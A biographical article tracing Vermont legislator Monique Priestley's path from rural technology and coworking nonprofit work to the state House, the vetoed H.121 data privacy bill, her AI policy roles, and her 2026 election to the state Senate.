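# Monique Priestley: from community technology work in Bradford, Vermont, to the state legislature

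## Technology work and The Space On Main in Bradford, to 2022

Monique Priestley is a Democratic member of the Vermont House of Representatives from Bradford, a town of about 2,800 people on the Connecticut River. States write much of US law on personal data and artificial intelligence (AI), and she sponsors such bills and works on them with legislators elsewhere. The Vermont Legislature's *Representative Monique Priestley* page lists her as co-chair of the national AI policy task force of Future Caucus, a network of younger legislators, and as a member of a similar group at the National Conference of State Legislatures.

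### How Vermont's legislature works

The General Assembly, Vermont's legislature, has a House of 150 members and a Senate of 30. Voters elect all of them, and the governor, every two years. Members can take up a stalled bill again in the second year of a term, but if it has not passed by the end of that year, a sponsor has to introduce a new one. Members usually meet from January until May or June, and most have other jobs. Ordinary members have no personal aides. Lawyers and fiscal analysts who serve the whole legislature draft bills and estimate their cost, but a member who wants to master a technical subject mostly has to do it herself, so members who already know the subject probably have an advantage.

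Once both chambers pass a bill in the same form, it goes to the governor, who can sign it, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Vermont's governor can veto only a whole bill, not single items in it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote of the members present in each chamber, which is 100 votes in the House and 20 in the Senate when everyone attends.

### Schooling and technology jobs

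Priestley grew up on a back road in Piermont, New Hampshire, across the river from Bradford, and moved to Bradford as a teenager. *Monique Priestley*, a profile on the voter information site BallotReady, lists her as webmaster and assistant to the technology coordinator at Oxbow High School from 2001 to 2007, starting three years before she graduated there. Later biographies credit her with 19 years in technology when the pandemic began and 24 years more recently, totals that are only correct if they include her years at Oxbow.

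She studied computer science and Russian at the University of Vermont, according to the University of Vermont's *Monique E. Priestley* page, which gives no dates or degree for that period. Her degrees came from elsewhere: an associate's in graphic design and a bachelor's in digital media from the state college at Lyndon in 2008, then a master's in digital media from the University of Washington in Seattle in 2011. (The Lyndon college has changed its name twice, so her profiles variously call it Lyndon State College, Northern Vermont University and Vermont State University.)

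In Seattle she joined CampusCE, an education software company, and stayed for about 14 years. The biography *Monique Priestley*, from the coworking conference GCUC, dates her start to 2010, while BallotReady dates it to 2011. BallotReady lists her as technical implementation manager and web designer until 2017, then Director of Digital until 2024. Public profiles give little beyond these titles. Implementation managers at software firms normally set up the product for each customer, so she may well have done that for colleges, though only the job title points to it.

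Most of that employment was remote. VTDigger (2019) dated her move back from Seattle to 2011, though she has described spending months at a time in each place while she worked out where to live. She also had smaller jobs near home, teaching as an adjunct at Lyndon in 2014–2015 and running social media for River Bend, a vocational school in Bradford, from 2016 to 2019.

### From the five-and-dime to a nonprofit

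Hill's 5 & 10, a family shop on Bradford's Main Street, closed in August 2015. It had sold rain boots, school supplies, fabric and much else since 1959. A month later, the owners of Perry's Oil, across the street, sold the business to a regional fuel supplier. The buyer kept the propane and heating oil business and dropped the rest, including a gas station, an appliance store and a liquor outlet. Hannah Palmer Egan, who interviewed Priestley for the weekly *Seven Days* in late 2018, wrote that the village center had gone from struggling shops to empty storefronts within weeks. Priestley recalled people leaving community meetings in tears.

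By then she regularly attended such meetings and was usually the youngest person in the room. People kept asking her how to engage young professionals. She told the Vermont Attorney General's Office, for its March 2019 *Vermonter of the Month* profile, that she had herself been wondering whether to go back to Seattle.

The idea she eventually put forward, a center offering classes on a sliding scale of fees, had started as a retirement plan. Marvin Harrison, treasurer of the Cohase Chamber of Commerce, was one of the few people who knew of it. (Cohase is the local name for the stretch of Vermont and New Hampshire around Bradford.) At a meeting of the Bradford Business Association, Harrison urged her to describe the plan to Angela Wendell, who owned the Hill's building, and other people gathered to listen. Priestley went home and searched online for how to start a nonprofit. She also sent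 out a survey, which drew 85 responses in a weekend, and then visited the respondents in their homes, studios and offices to ask what they needed and what they would pay. By her own estimate, she had met informally with about 300 people by the time the center opened.

Accounts differ on when that meeting took place. Palmer Egan's interview gives late 2015. But in the earliest report, which the regional daily Valley News published in November 2017, Priestley placed the worried meetings and her decision to act in the fall of 2016. A later case study of the workspace also gives 2016, which is the more likely date.

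Valley News reported that Priestley registered The Space On Main as a nonprofit in the summer of 2017 and formed a ten-member board. The *Space on Main* entry in Gudsy's charity directory dates the organization's federal tax exemption to July 2017. BallotReady has an entry that begins in 2019, but her title changed from president to executive director that year, so the entry appears to reflect her new post, not a later founding.

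In 2017, Priestley wanted to raise $100,000 to renovate 7,000 square feet of the old store and cover the first six months of running costs. She thought about 25 monthly members would cover its costs in the long run. She hoped to open in the first quarter of 2018 and was ready to sign the lease even if the fundraising fell short. She argued that people needed the space for internet access as much as for company. High-speed connections did not reach everyone in the area and cell service was unreliable, so people with remote jobs like hers could struggle to work from home. She said some had told her, "If this space doesn't happen, we can't live here anymore." Sarah Copeland Hanzas, who at the time ran a café on Main Street and represented Bradford in the Vermont House, also backed the plan, saying that telecommuters in the surrounding hills needed a meeting space and a fast connection.

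The Space On Main opened in October 2018, at least six months later than planned.

### What it offered

Members paid monthly dues for fast internet, shared and private work areas, a conference room and cheaper classes. Local nonprofits and businesses booked the event space for meetings and retreats. By the time of Palmer Egan's interview, in the second month, the space had 16 full-time members, fewer than the 25 Priestley had expected to need, and more than 1,000 people had come in for a class, workshop or meet-up. By March 2019 Priestley put the number of visitors at about 2,300, some of them from as far as 45 minutes away on either side of the river. It is unclear whether this figure counts people or visits.

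The Space on Main added its workshop equipment after it opened. Its home page now advertises 3D printers, a laser cutter and a podcasting studio, along with day camps and after-school programs in robotics, electronics, computer programming and digital literacy. *Monique Priestley* (Warn, 2024), a profile for the candidate-training group Emerge Vermont, also lists Girls Who Code, a national program of coding clubs for girls. Priestley taught some of the youth science and technology sessions and some of the business planning herself. The home page menu also includes "Code for UV" (presumably Upper Valley), but doesn't describe it. None of these sources gives enrollment figures for the youth programs.

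In 2020, Priestley brought in CO.STARTERS, a business course in which would-be owners work through their plans as a group, through a partnership with the Vermont startup program LaunchVT. The pandemic interrupted the course after the first group, and classes resumed in the spring of 2022. FINSYNC's *How a Vermont Coworking Space is Building Community for Rural Entrepreneurs* reports nearly 90 graduates over about two years.

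### Money and results

Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax filings, has figures for each year since the opening. Its *Space on Main* pages give the following figures for the first four years, each ending in June.

| Year to June | Revenue | Gifts and grants | Fees | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $106,677 | $76,163 | $30,514 | $69,974 |
| 2020 | $80,916 | $37,447 | $43,368 | $68,789 |
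| 2021 | $179,621 | $144,125 | $35,496 | $67,921 |
| 2022 | $181,631 | $117,264 | $64,367 | $203,729 |

Fees never covered the organization's expenses. They paid for a little under two-thirds in the best year, which ended in June 2020, and less than a third in the year to June 2022. Donations and grants made up the difference. In the year to June 2021, the organization received far more grant money than it spent, and a good part of the surplus seems to have gone into equipment and staff the following year. Siviq lists machinery and equipment rising in value from $6,529 to $68,117 by June 2022, and a payroll of $47,431. The organization still depended on grants in the year to June 2024, when Siviq lists government grants of $96,500 and membership dues of $78,076, out of revenue of $227,823.

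In 2019 Priestley took no salary from The Space On Main. She ran the memberships around her full-time remote job and cleaned the place at weekends. This was not unusual for a Vermont coworking space. VTDigger found that year that most had low budgets and relied on donations and volunteers, often in donated premises. In 2020, when *Vermont Business Magazine* named her a Rising Star, she said in VermontBiz's profile, *Monique Priestley*, that she wanted to turn The Space On Main into a sustainable business "rather than a volunteer side-hustle". Its filings list no pay for officers through June 2022. In the year to June 2024 her salary as executive director was $76,000, and she has since left the post.

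It is much harder to say whether the workspace revived Bradford. FINSYNC, which sells banking services to small businesses, announced that the project had powered 3% of the town to launch businesses. That figure is the nearly 90 graduates divided by the town's population, but the classes drew people from surrounding towns and from New Hampshire, and finishing a course does not mean that someone started a business. FINSYNC doesn't give the number of businesses that graduates started or how many survived. It reports that some graduates had begun to hire. It also quotes Priestley as saying the town had "more energy" for supporting people who start businesses, but this is anecdotal evidence from the workspace's founder.

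In 2018, Priestley was more cautious than her admirers about the effect of The Space On Main. She told Palmer Egan that people had begun telling her they wanted to buy a building and open a pub or a bed-and-breakfast, but she did not know whether such projects were moving faster than before or whether she was just hearing about them more. Asked a few months later how the community had responded, she answered, "Honestly, mixed." Some residents had paid for it and guided it from the start, while others did not see the point of it or had never heard of it. The record does support the smaller claim that a vacant store became a working public room with a good internet connection and was still in use years later.

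### Pandemic recovery work

In 2020 the Center for Women & Enterprise, a New England nonprofit that helps women start and grow businesses, recruited Priestley as its Vermont project manager for COVID business recovery. The money came from the federal Small Business Administration, as a supplement to the funding of the nonprofit's Vermont women's business center. According to VermontBiz's announcement *The CWEVT welcomes new staff*, her job was to support women business owners across the state and build partnerships with local organizations.

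The Vermont Legislature's biography from her first term dates this work to 2020–2022, while BallotReady ends it in 2021. A change of role may explain the difference, since GCUC's 2022 biography describes her as a business counselor at the center. Priestley spoke of the Seattle job in the past tense in 2020, but the same 2022 biography still lists her as CampusCE's Director of Digital, so she appears to have kept that position in some form throughout. None of these profiles gives the number of businesses she helped. The post extended her community service beyond the Bradford area, where she had done most of it until then. During the pandemic, she said, regional, state and national recovery groups began asking for her advice.

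### Town and nonprofit boards

Priestley joined her first board when a resident, Nancy Jones, recruited her for the town's conservation commission. She told Palmer Egan that one invitation led to another. By late 2018 she chaired the town's board of civil authority, which in Vermont oversees local elections and hears appeals over property assessments, and its board of abatement, which can forgive tax bills. She was also secretary of the public safety commission, a library trustee, a new member of the planning commission and president of the Cohase Rotary Club. The Chamber of Commerce, where she was secretary, named her its Citizen of the Year.

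Her later posts were regional and focused more on economic development. By 2022 she chaired both the Green Mountain Economic Development Corporation and Vital Communities, a nonprofit that works across the Upper Valley, and sat on the boards of the Vermont Council on Rural Development and Community Capital of Vermont. According to her official biography, she has served on more than two dozen municipal commissions and nonprofit boards. She was also in Emerge Vermont's class of 2022, which trained Democratic women to run for office, and ran for the House that year.

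## Election to the Vermont House and the first data privacy bill, 2022 to 2024

### The 2022 campaign

On April 28, 2022, Rep. Sarah Copeland Hanzas of Bradford announced that she was running for secretary of state, and Priestley entered the race for her House seat the same day. The seat's district, Orange-2, covers Bradford, Fairlee and West Fairlee. Copeland Hanzas had first won her seat in 2004. Valley News' *Vt. Rep. Sarah Copeland Hanzas is running for secretary of state* (2022) lists majority leader and chair of the Government Operations Committee among her posts.

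Priestley's 2022 press release, *Monique Priestley Announces Her Run for State Representative of Orange-2*, included an endorsement from Copeland Hanzas, so the two had evidently talked beforehand. In a 2024 interview on "The Data Diva" Talks Privacy Podcast (*The Data Diva E209*), Priestley remembered Copeland Hanzas telling her, "all right, you're up."

When the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia surveyed candidates that year, Priestley named housing as the greatest concern she had heard from voters. She also wanted funding, permitting and support programs that suited rural businesses and nonprofits, and better access to child care, education, insurance and health care. Technology law was not in her platform, and her answers mentioned technology only as part of her work history.

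Priestley, 36, faced Lance Mills, 65, of Fairlee in the Democratic primary on August 9, Valley News reported. She won by 515 votes to 185, according to the secretary of state's results in the Vermont Election Archive's *2022 State Representative Democratic Primary*. She carried Bradford by more than five to one but Fairlee by only 109 to 104.

In November she faced Zachary Lang, a Republican who also lived in Bradford. Community News Service's *Vacancy draws two challengers* reported that both candidates focused their campaigns on economic development but differed along party lines on how to achieve it. She won by 1,218 votes to 718, with about 63% of the vote.

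### Her posts in the first term

Priestley took office on January 4, 2023, with the seat she had asked for on the House Commerce Committee, the most powerful of her posts. A House committee takes testimony on a bill, rewrites it and decides whether to send it to the full House, and many bills never get that far. Commerce handles bills on consumer protection, business and economic development. It had 11 members, so each had a real say over the text. Priestley was also its clerk, who records its votes, but that title carries little extra authority.

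None of her other posts gave her a direct role in writing privacy law. She is now vice chair of the Joint Information Technology Oversight Committee, which reviews the state government's own technology projects. Its members can question officials and recommend changes, but they do not set rules for private companies. She was also clerk of the Rural Caucus, according to Future Caucus' *Vermont Representative Monique Priestley (D)*. Caucuses coordinate legislators' positions, so their influence depends on how many votes their members can gather.

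In 2023 the legislature elected her to the University of Vermont's board of trustees, and the university lists her term as ending in March 2029. The board oversees the university's budget and tuition, and the legislature chooses nine of its 25 members.

She also joined the task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy at the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves legislators and their staff in every state. The task force connects members with people elsewhere who are writing similar bills, but it cannot pass laws.

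### How she came to privacy law

Priestley had asked to serve on the Commerce Committee because of her nonprofit and economic development work. She told the "Data Diva" podcast that she hadn't realized it would handle consumer protection bills and was "pleasantly surprised" when it did. The first one she worked on dealt with something like payday lending by financial technology firms. She worked on data privacy next, in 2023, and that year also led work on a right-to-repair bill, which was meant to give people the means to fix equipment they own.

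Her technology career helps explain her interest in data privacy. At CampusCE, she had connected the company's software to payment processors and customer record systems. That kind of work involves passing personal data between companies' systems, which is much of what a privacy law regulates.

But it doesn't seem to have made her a privacy campaigner. She said that a couple of years before the interview, she still considered social media a fair trade for her data and thought a more cautious relative was paranoid. A privacy bill reached her because of her committee seat, and her experience probably explains why she was the new member who volunteered to keep working on it. She also had less competition than she might have had on housing or taxes. In Emerge Vermont's 2024 profile, she described a lot of fear among her colleagues about technology policy.

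Priestley wrote in *Every breath you take, every move you make* (2024), a commentary for VTDigger, that the committee had worked on data privacy for more than a decade. Vermont had also been the first state to pass a law on data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship.

### What H.121 required of companies

H.121 set general rules for businesses that hold personal data. It applied only to those with data on at least 25,000 consumers, about 4% of the state's population, according to the Vermont Attorney General's Office's *Statement From Attorney General Clark on Governor's Veto of H.121* (2024).

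Priestley's commentary describes the version the House passed. It let Vermonters see the data a company held about them, correct it and have it deleted. They could opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and automated profiling used in significant decisions. For sensitive data, such as fingerprints, DNA, precise location or a Social Security number, a company needed the person's consent first. It also had to disclose how it would use data, keep the data secure, assess the risks and limit what it shared.

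The final bill also had data minimization rules, which limit how much data a company may collect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Peak Privacy* traces these rules to a new Maryland law and most of the bill's framework to Connecticut's law. Another part, known as the Kids Code, required social media platforms to change their algorithms for users under 18.

The most contested provision was the private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law instead of leaving enforcement to the attorney general. In Tech Policy Press' *Vermont Data Privacy Act Passed*, Priestley said that people could use it only against data brokers and "large data holders", and only over sensitive data and consumer health data. A large data holder was a company that processed the records of at least 100,000 Vermont residents a year, about a sixth of the population. A company also had time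 to fix the violation before it could be sued, which Priestley put at 60 days and Attorney General Charity Clark at 45 to 90.

People who sued could recover only actual damages, meaning losses they could prove. An earlier version of the bill had offered statutory damages, which are sums that the law fixes in advance. Dropping them was a large concession because fixed sums add up quickly when thousands of people sue together, while losses from the misuse of a fingerprint are often hard to prove.

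The right was also temporary. Clark's statement gives 2027 as its expiration date, but under the bill's text it would begin that year and end in 2029. IAPP's *PRA, novelty highlight Vermont's comprehensive privacy bill* reported that the state would have to review how well the right was working during that period.

### Priestley's part in drafting it

Michael Marcotte, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, was the lead sponsor of H.121. By Priestley's account, the committee spent most of 2023 on a first draft and then decided not to move it forward. She asked to keep working on it over the summer, at first with the vice chair, Stephanie Jerome.

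Marcotte wanted to base the next draft on Connecticut's law, so Priestley called James Maroney, the state senator behind it. She asked him what he had put in his bill and what he wished he could have added. He introduced her to people who had advised him, including privacy advocates and people from industry. She then consulted law professors, attorneys general's offices and legislators around the country, and visited a friend who worked on privacy in the European Union. The private right of action drew on drafts of the American Privacy Rights Act, a proposed federal law, though she said Vermont had "right-sized" it.

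Priestley was learning legislative procedure at the same time. After she had spent hundreds of hours in private conversations about the bill, Marcotte told her to repeat the important ones as public testimony so they would be on the record.

Press accounts call Priestley the bill's sponsor, a lead sponsor or a co-sponsor. Her role is clearer from a 94-page amendment that 11 representatives proposed on May 9, 2024, to replace the entire bill. The Vermont Legislature's text lists her first, followed by the other ten, including Marcotte and Jerome, in alphabetical order.

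### Lobbying and the Senate

The Commerce Committee voted 11 to 0 to approve H.121, and the House then passed it 139 to 0. Priestley said that about three weeks before the committee's vote, lobbyists had told the committee they were giving up on the House and would try the Senate.

She described lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Meta, carmakers, data brokers, insurers, banks, hospitals and utilities. Her colleagues began sending them all to her. She met anyone who asked and put the same questions to each. Some of her friends belonged to trade associations and forwarded her the emails those groups sent their members about the bill. She wrote answers to each claim, with help from law professors and people in the technology industry, and sent them to every legislator.

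In *Big Tech Tried to Kill My State's Privacy Bill* (2024), she argued that large technology companies mostly lobbied through other groups. Her main example was the Connected Commerce Council, which presents itself as a voice for small business. She wrote that big technology companies fund it and that it had once counted among its members small businesses that had never heard of it.

Most of this detail comes from Priestley, who had an obvious interest in how people saw the bill's opponents. But legislators from other states told similar stories at a hearing she and her colleagues held in spring 2024. EPIC's *State Lawmakers Testify About Industry Influence on Privacy Bills in Vermont Hearing* reports that Rep. Maggie O'Neil of Maine said companies there had organized local businesses, including the retailer L.L. Bean, to speak for them. Maryland's Sara Love described advertisements against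 her state's bill during the Baltimore Orioles' opening game.

Priestley's larger claims are harder to check. She said "millions of dollars" had been spent in Vermont but gave no breakdown. She also believed that one person or organization had supplied most of the talking points, and said several people had since confirmed this, but she did not name them. She later told Privacy Daily that the lobbying on privacy in 2024 and 2025 was the strongest that people at the legislature had ever seen (*Vermont-Proposed Daniel's Law Held to 2026, Says Bill's Author*, 2025).

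The Senate rewrote the bill. Priestley called the Senate version "super watered down", and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supported the House text, also considered it much weaker. She thought some senators intended to let H.121 run out of time while passing the Kids Code, a separate bill, so the House combined the two.

The House and Senate sent competing versions of the bill back and forth. Toward the end, Priestley spent three days working on a compromise text with the legislature's lawyers. The night before the vote, Marcotte called to tell her that the Senate wanted to negotiate over the private right of action. She thought the changes were minor and agreed, but the Senate then wrote them into its own version instead of the compromise. This led to more bargaining, during which utilities and health care companies pressed for exemptions.

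Both chambers finally agreed on the bill as the session closed on the night of May 10. Priestley said the Senate passed it on a voice vote, and The Record reported a House vote of 139 to 3.

### The veto and the objections

Gov. Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed H.121 on June 13, 2024, the first time a governor had vetoed a comprehensive privacy bill. In his veto letter, Scott (2024) wrote that the private right of action would make Vermont "a national outlier" and more hostile to businesses and nonprofits than any other state. He wanted to wait on the Kids Code because courts had blocked a similar California law as a likely violation of the First Amendment. He also objected that the bill's complexity and unusual definitions would burden small and mid-sized businesses. He proposed that Vermont adopt Connecticut's law instead, as New Hampshire largely had.

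Clark replied the next day that the legislature had revised the Kids Code in light of the California ruling and had delayed it until July 2025 to give the courts more time. She did not expect defending it to cost her office anything extra.

In response to concerns about the cost to small firms, Clark and Priestley both said the bill did not cover small businesses. Priestley, who taught business planning at The Space On Main, said she did not want to hurt them. She argued that most had never considered how many outside software companies held their customers' data, and that this put them at more risk than complying would. She was arranging free compliance training so that some could test the rules before the next bill.

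The Connected Commerce Council argued that limits on data would make online advertising more expensive and less effective for small businesses. The small-business exemption did not fully answer this objection, because a shop too small for H.121 to cover would still buy ads from platforms that the bill did cover, and some of those platforms' users would presumably opt out of targeting. Priestley replied that companies could still contact their customers and measure how well their ads worked, which is true of the provisions she described but doesn't show whether ads would cost more.

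The same council warned that the private right of action would expose small businesses to plaintiffs' lawyers. That warning is hard to reconcile with the final text's 100,000-person threshold. Scott conceded that the provision was narrow but thought it would still hurt mid-sized employers. The concern makes more sense for Vermont's larger institutions, such as a big hospital network or electric utility, which could well hold data on 100,000 residents and would then depend on the bill's exemptions. Priestley pointed out that Vermont's Consumer Protection Act, which dates from the 1960s, already allowed people to sue, and she saw the industry's campaign as an attempt to weaken that older right.

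Scott was largely correct that the bill was out of line with other states' laws. By June 2024, 18 states had comprehensive privacy laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum judged that Vermont's could reach further than any of them. Clark called the governor's description "simply false" and cited the older right to sue, but that right comes from a different law. Her better argument was that Connecticut's own legislators had testified in favor of improving on their law, and that Vermont businesses had asked for some of the departures from it. Priestley did not aim to match other states. She thought states had been copying each other in a hurry, and that some legislators were unhappy with the laws they had passed.

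She also disputed how the governor's office described public opinion. By her account, the office told legislators that 200 businesses had asked for a veto and that nobody had written in support. A reporter then obtained the messages through a public records request. As she recalled, 88 asked Scott to sign the bill and 83 asked him to veto it.

### The override votes

The legislature returned on June 17 to vote on seven vetoes. The House voted to override the veto of H.121 by 128 to 17, with five members absent, according to the Vermont Legislature's *Roll Call Vote Record* (2024). With 29 senators voting, the override needed 20 votes in the Senate. The Vermont Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2024) records 14 in favor and 15 against, so the veto stood. The other six overrides succeeded.

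Senators debated the bill for nearly an hour, but they already knew the override would fail. VTDigger's *Vermont Legislature overrides six vetoes in one day, setting new record* (2024) quotes an email that Sen. Kesha Ram Hinsdale sent to colleagues the night before. She wrote that Sen. Dick Sears's death earlier that month would alone have left supporters short of the 20 votes they needed, and that they had lost seven more as senators had time to consider what the private right of action would mean for Vermont employers. Ram Hinsdale voted to override.

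Eight Democrats joined the Senate's seven Republicans in sustaining the veto. Four of the Democrats (Christopher Bray, Brian Campion, Ann Cummings and Mark MacDonald) voted to override every other veto that day, so they evidently objected to this bill in particular.

Priestley blamed lobbying for the seven lost votes. Ram Hinsdale's explanation is compatible with hers, since senators may have reconsidered the bill after the session because businesses contacted them. If the Senate passed H.121 by voice vote in May, there is no roll call from that vote to show who changed sides.

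Priestley said that people called her the night before the vote and offered to win back all of those senators if she dropped the private right of action. She and her allies refused. An override applies to a bill exactly as the governor vetoed it, so the deal would presumably have required a new bill. That was possible, because the legislature introduced and passed a short health insurance bill the same day. If Priestley and her allies had accepted the deal, Vermont would probably have had a privacy law in 2024, though one that she would have considered much weaker. By April 2026, the draft of a successor bill before her committee no longer included the private right of action, an omission that EPIC (2026) called a massive concession to opponents.

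### Awards and re-election

Priestley received national recognition despite the defeat. In 2024 the Council of State Governments, which serves officials from all branches of state government, put her on its national list of 20 leaders under 40. EPIC, an ally that had supported H.121 and campaigned alongside her, gave her its National Champion of Freedom award. The University of Vermont's biography attributes both honors to her work on technology policy.

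On November 5, 2024, Priestley beat Lang again, by 1,314 votes to 1,138. Her share fell from about 63% to 53%, although she received 96 more votes than in 2022, because Lang gained 420. Ballotpedia lists her campaign spending as $1,247, down from $17,707 two years earlier, which may have contributed to the narrower margin. Republicans gained seats across Vermont that year after steep increases in property taxes, so the result is not good evidence of what voters thought of H.121. Democrats lost their two-thirds majorities in both chambers, and Scott won another term, so Priestley's next privacy bill would need either his agreement or a substantial number of Republican votes.

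## AI bills, national work and the Senate race, 2025 to 2026

Priestley began her second term in January 2025 and stayed on the House Commerce Committee. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research center at Columbia University, lists data privacy, AI, right to repair and the future of work as her main subjects that term.

### Privacy and data broker bills

The new comprehensive privacy bill before her committee in April 2026 left out the private right of action, the part of H.121 that Scott had objected to most. Democrats no longer had enough votes to override a veto on their own. Removing the provision addressed the industry's warnings about lawsuits but not its complaint about the cost of online advertising, because the limits on data would apply no matter who enforced them.

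She also wrote a Vermont version of Daniel's Law. New Jersey passed the original in 2020, after a gunman found a federal judge's home address, went to her house and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. The New Jersey law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses, and sue those that refuse. Many data brokers sell addresses, which makes them an obvious target. Companies sued in New Jersey have argued that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting truthful information.

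Priestley told Privacy Daily in 2025 that her bill would wait until 2026. That report and EPIC's criticism of the privacy draft both came before the 2026 session ended, so neither shows whether the bills passed. Any that failed would have to be reintroduced in 2027.

### Her concerns about AI

Priestley's official Vermont Legislature biography lists her policy priorities as consumer protections and the future of work. Her Knight Institute biography puts AI under consumer protection, alongside privacy and repair. Neither mentions catastrophic risks from AI.

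The parts of H.121 on automated profiling and on social media algorithms for minors better show what consumer protection means here. Both concern harm that existing software can do to individuals.

### Work with other states

Future Caucus' *Representative Monique Priestley (D-VT)* lists her as co-chair of the organization's National Task Force on State AI Policy. She is also on the legislative steering committee of the State AI Policy Forum, run by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. At the National Conference of State Legislatures, besides the task force she joined in her first term, she sits on two standing committees, one on technology and communications and the other on labor and economic development.

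Her biographies do not describe her contributions to these groups, but membership gives her regular contact with legislators in other states, whose advice she had already relied on when drafting H.121.

She has also gone through several leadership programs for state legislators, most recently the Council of State Governments' Henry Toll Fellowship in 2025.

### Leaving The Space On Main

Priestley has left her job as executive director of The Space On Main and now works as an independent consultant. Her official biography describes the work as strategic consulting and digital services in technology, economic development, community engagement and entrepreneurship. It doesn't name any clients.

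The biography doesn't date the change either, but in Valley News' October candidate survey, *VT Senate Orange District* (2026), she said she had founded and led the workspace for nine years. Nine years from 2017 would put her departure in 2026.

Her legislative pay is low: Ballotpedia lists a base salary of $897.29 a week, paid only during the session.

### A vacancy in the Senate

The Orange County Senate district elects one senator and covers 13 towns, including the three in Priestley's House district. In November 2024, Larry Hart, a Republican from Topsham, beat the incumbent, Mark MacDonald, one of the Democrats who had voted to sustain the veto of H.121. Hart resigned in October 2025, citing his health.

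Priestley announced on October 29, 2025, that she would run for the seat in 2026. She said her campaign would focus on housing, climate resilience, affordability, economic fairness and government transparency. As in 2022, technology was not among her main issues.

In January 2026, Governor Scott filled the vacancy by appointing John Benson, a Republican civil engineer who chaired the selectboard, or town governing board, in Brookfield and had been the town's fire chief for 28 years. Priestley would therefore face an incumbent who had never been elected to the seat.

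### The primary

Rose Lucenti of Randolph challenged Priestley for the Democratic nomination. Lucenti, 68, had retired after 45 years at the Vermont Department of Labor and was running for the legislature for the first time. She campaigned on the rising cost of living.

By the summer Priestley was putting more weight on her technology work. Umpleby (2026) reported in *Orange County candidates offer differing backgrounds for Senate seat* that she wanted more influence over issues such as data protection. "We need somebody on the Senate side that understands tech policy," Priestley said. She also promised to be a stronger champion for rural Vermont.

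Her argument had some basis, since the Senate had weakened H.121 and then sustained the veto. A single vote also counts for more in the smaller chamber. But several of the senators who sustained the veto were worried about lawsuits against Vermont employers, and a colleague with more technical knowledge might not have changed their minds.

Priestley won the primary on August 11 with 1,874 votes to Lucenti's 745. Valley News (2026) put their shares at 64% and 25.5%, but those percentages seem to include blank ballots. Priestley received about 71% of the votes cast for a candidate.

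### The general election

Priestley ran in November as the nominee of both the Democratic and Progressive parties, which Vermont allows. In the October survey she named the economy as the state's biggest issue, pointing to housing, property taxes and health care. She also said she would keep pushing to rein in large technology companies. Benson did not respond to the survey.

Both parties treated the seat as competitive. Wells-Spackman's *After upsets in 2024, parties focus on key races* (2026) named Orange County as one of three districts where party leaders were directing attention and money. The Vermont Political Observer, a liberal blog, called the race one of the year's more expensive Senate campaigns in *Still Liveblogging Election Night in Vermont* (2026).

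Priestley beat Benson on November 3. Hers was one of at least four Senate seats that Democrats took from Republicans, according to *Vermont Democrats make major Statehouse gains amid nationwide ‘blue wave’* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). The others were in Addison County, Grand Isle County and Chittenden North.

Democrats gained across the state and the country, so her victory is weak evidence of what voters thought of her technology bills. Not everyone voted a straight party ticket. Scott won a sixth term as governor on the same day, and *Democrats gain across Upper Valley; Republicans hold Senate District 8* (Baker and O'Grady, 2026) quotes a Bradford voter who praised him for getting a lot done with Democrats.

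In *Last night's winners and losers in Vermont*, written for the advocacy group VPIRG, Burns (2026) linked some Republican defeats to Scott's veto of H.727, a bipartisan bill on AI data centers. The national swing could also explain those defeats.

### The new Senate and her position in December 2026

Democrats will hold 20 of the 30 Senate seats, the number needed to override a veto when every senator attends. The chamber will also have one Progressive, one independent and eight Republicans. In the House, Burns counts 109 Democrats and Progressives, nine more than an override requires.

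That again makes it possible to pass a privacy law over Scott's veto. But Democrats also had a supermajority in June 2024, when eight of their senators voted to sustain his veto of H.121. In the new Senate, if every member attends and all the Republicans vote to sustain a veto, the Democrats and the Progressive can lose only one of their own votes and still override it, or two if the independent joins them.

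Priestley is a senator-elect and still represents Orange-2. Her House term ends on January 6, 2027, when the new legislature convenes and she moves to the Senate. She will then leave the House Commerce Committee.

Priestley does not yet have Senate committee assignments. A panel of the lieutenant governor, the Senate's president pro tempore and a third senator elected by the chamber makes them. Two of the panel's members will change, since Molly Gray won back the lieutenant governor's office in November and Philip Baruth, the president pro tempore, did not run again. The panel's choices will determine whether Priestley can work on technology bills in committee, as she did in the House, or has to wait until they reach the Senate floor.
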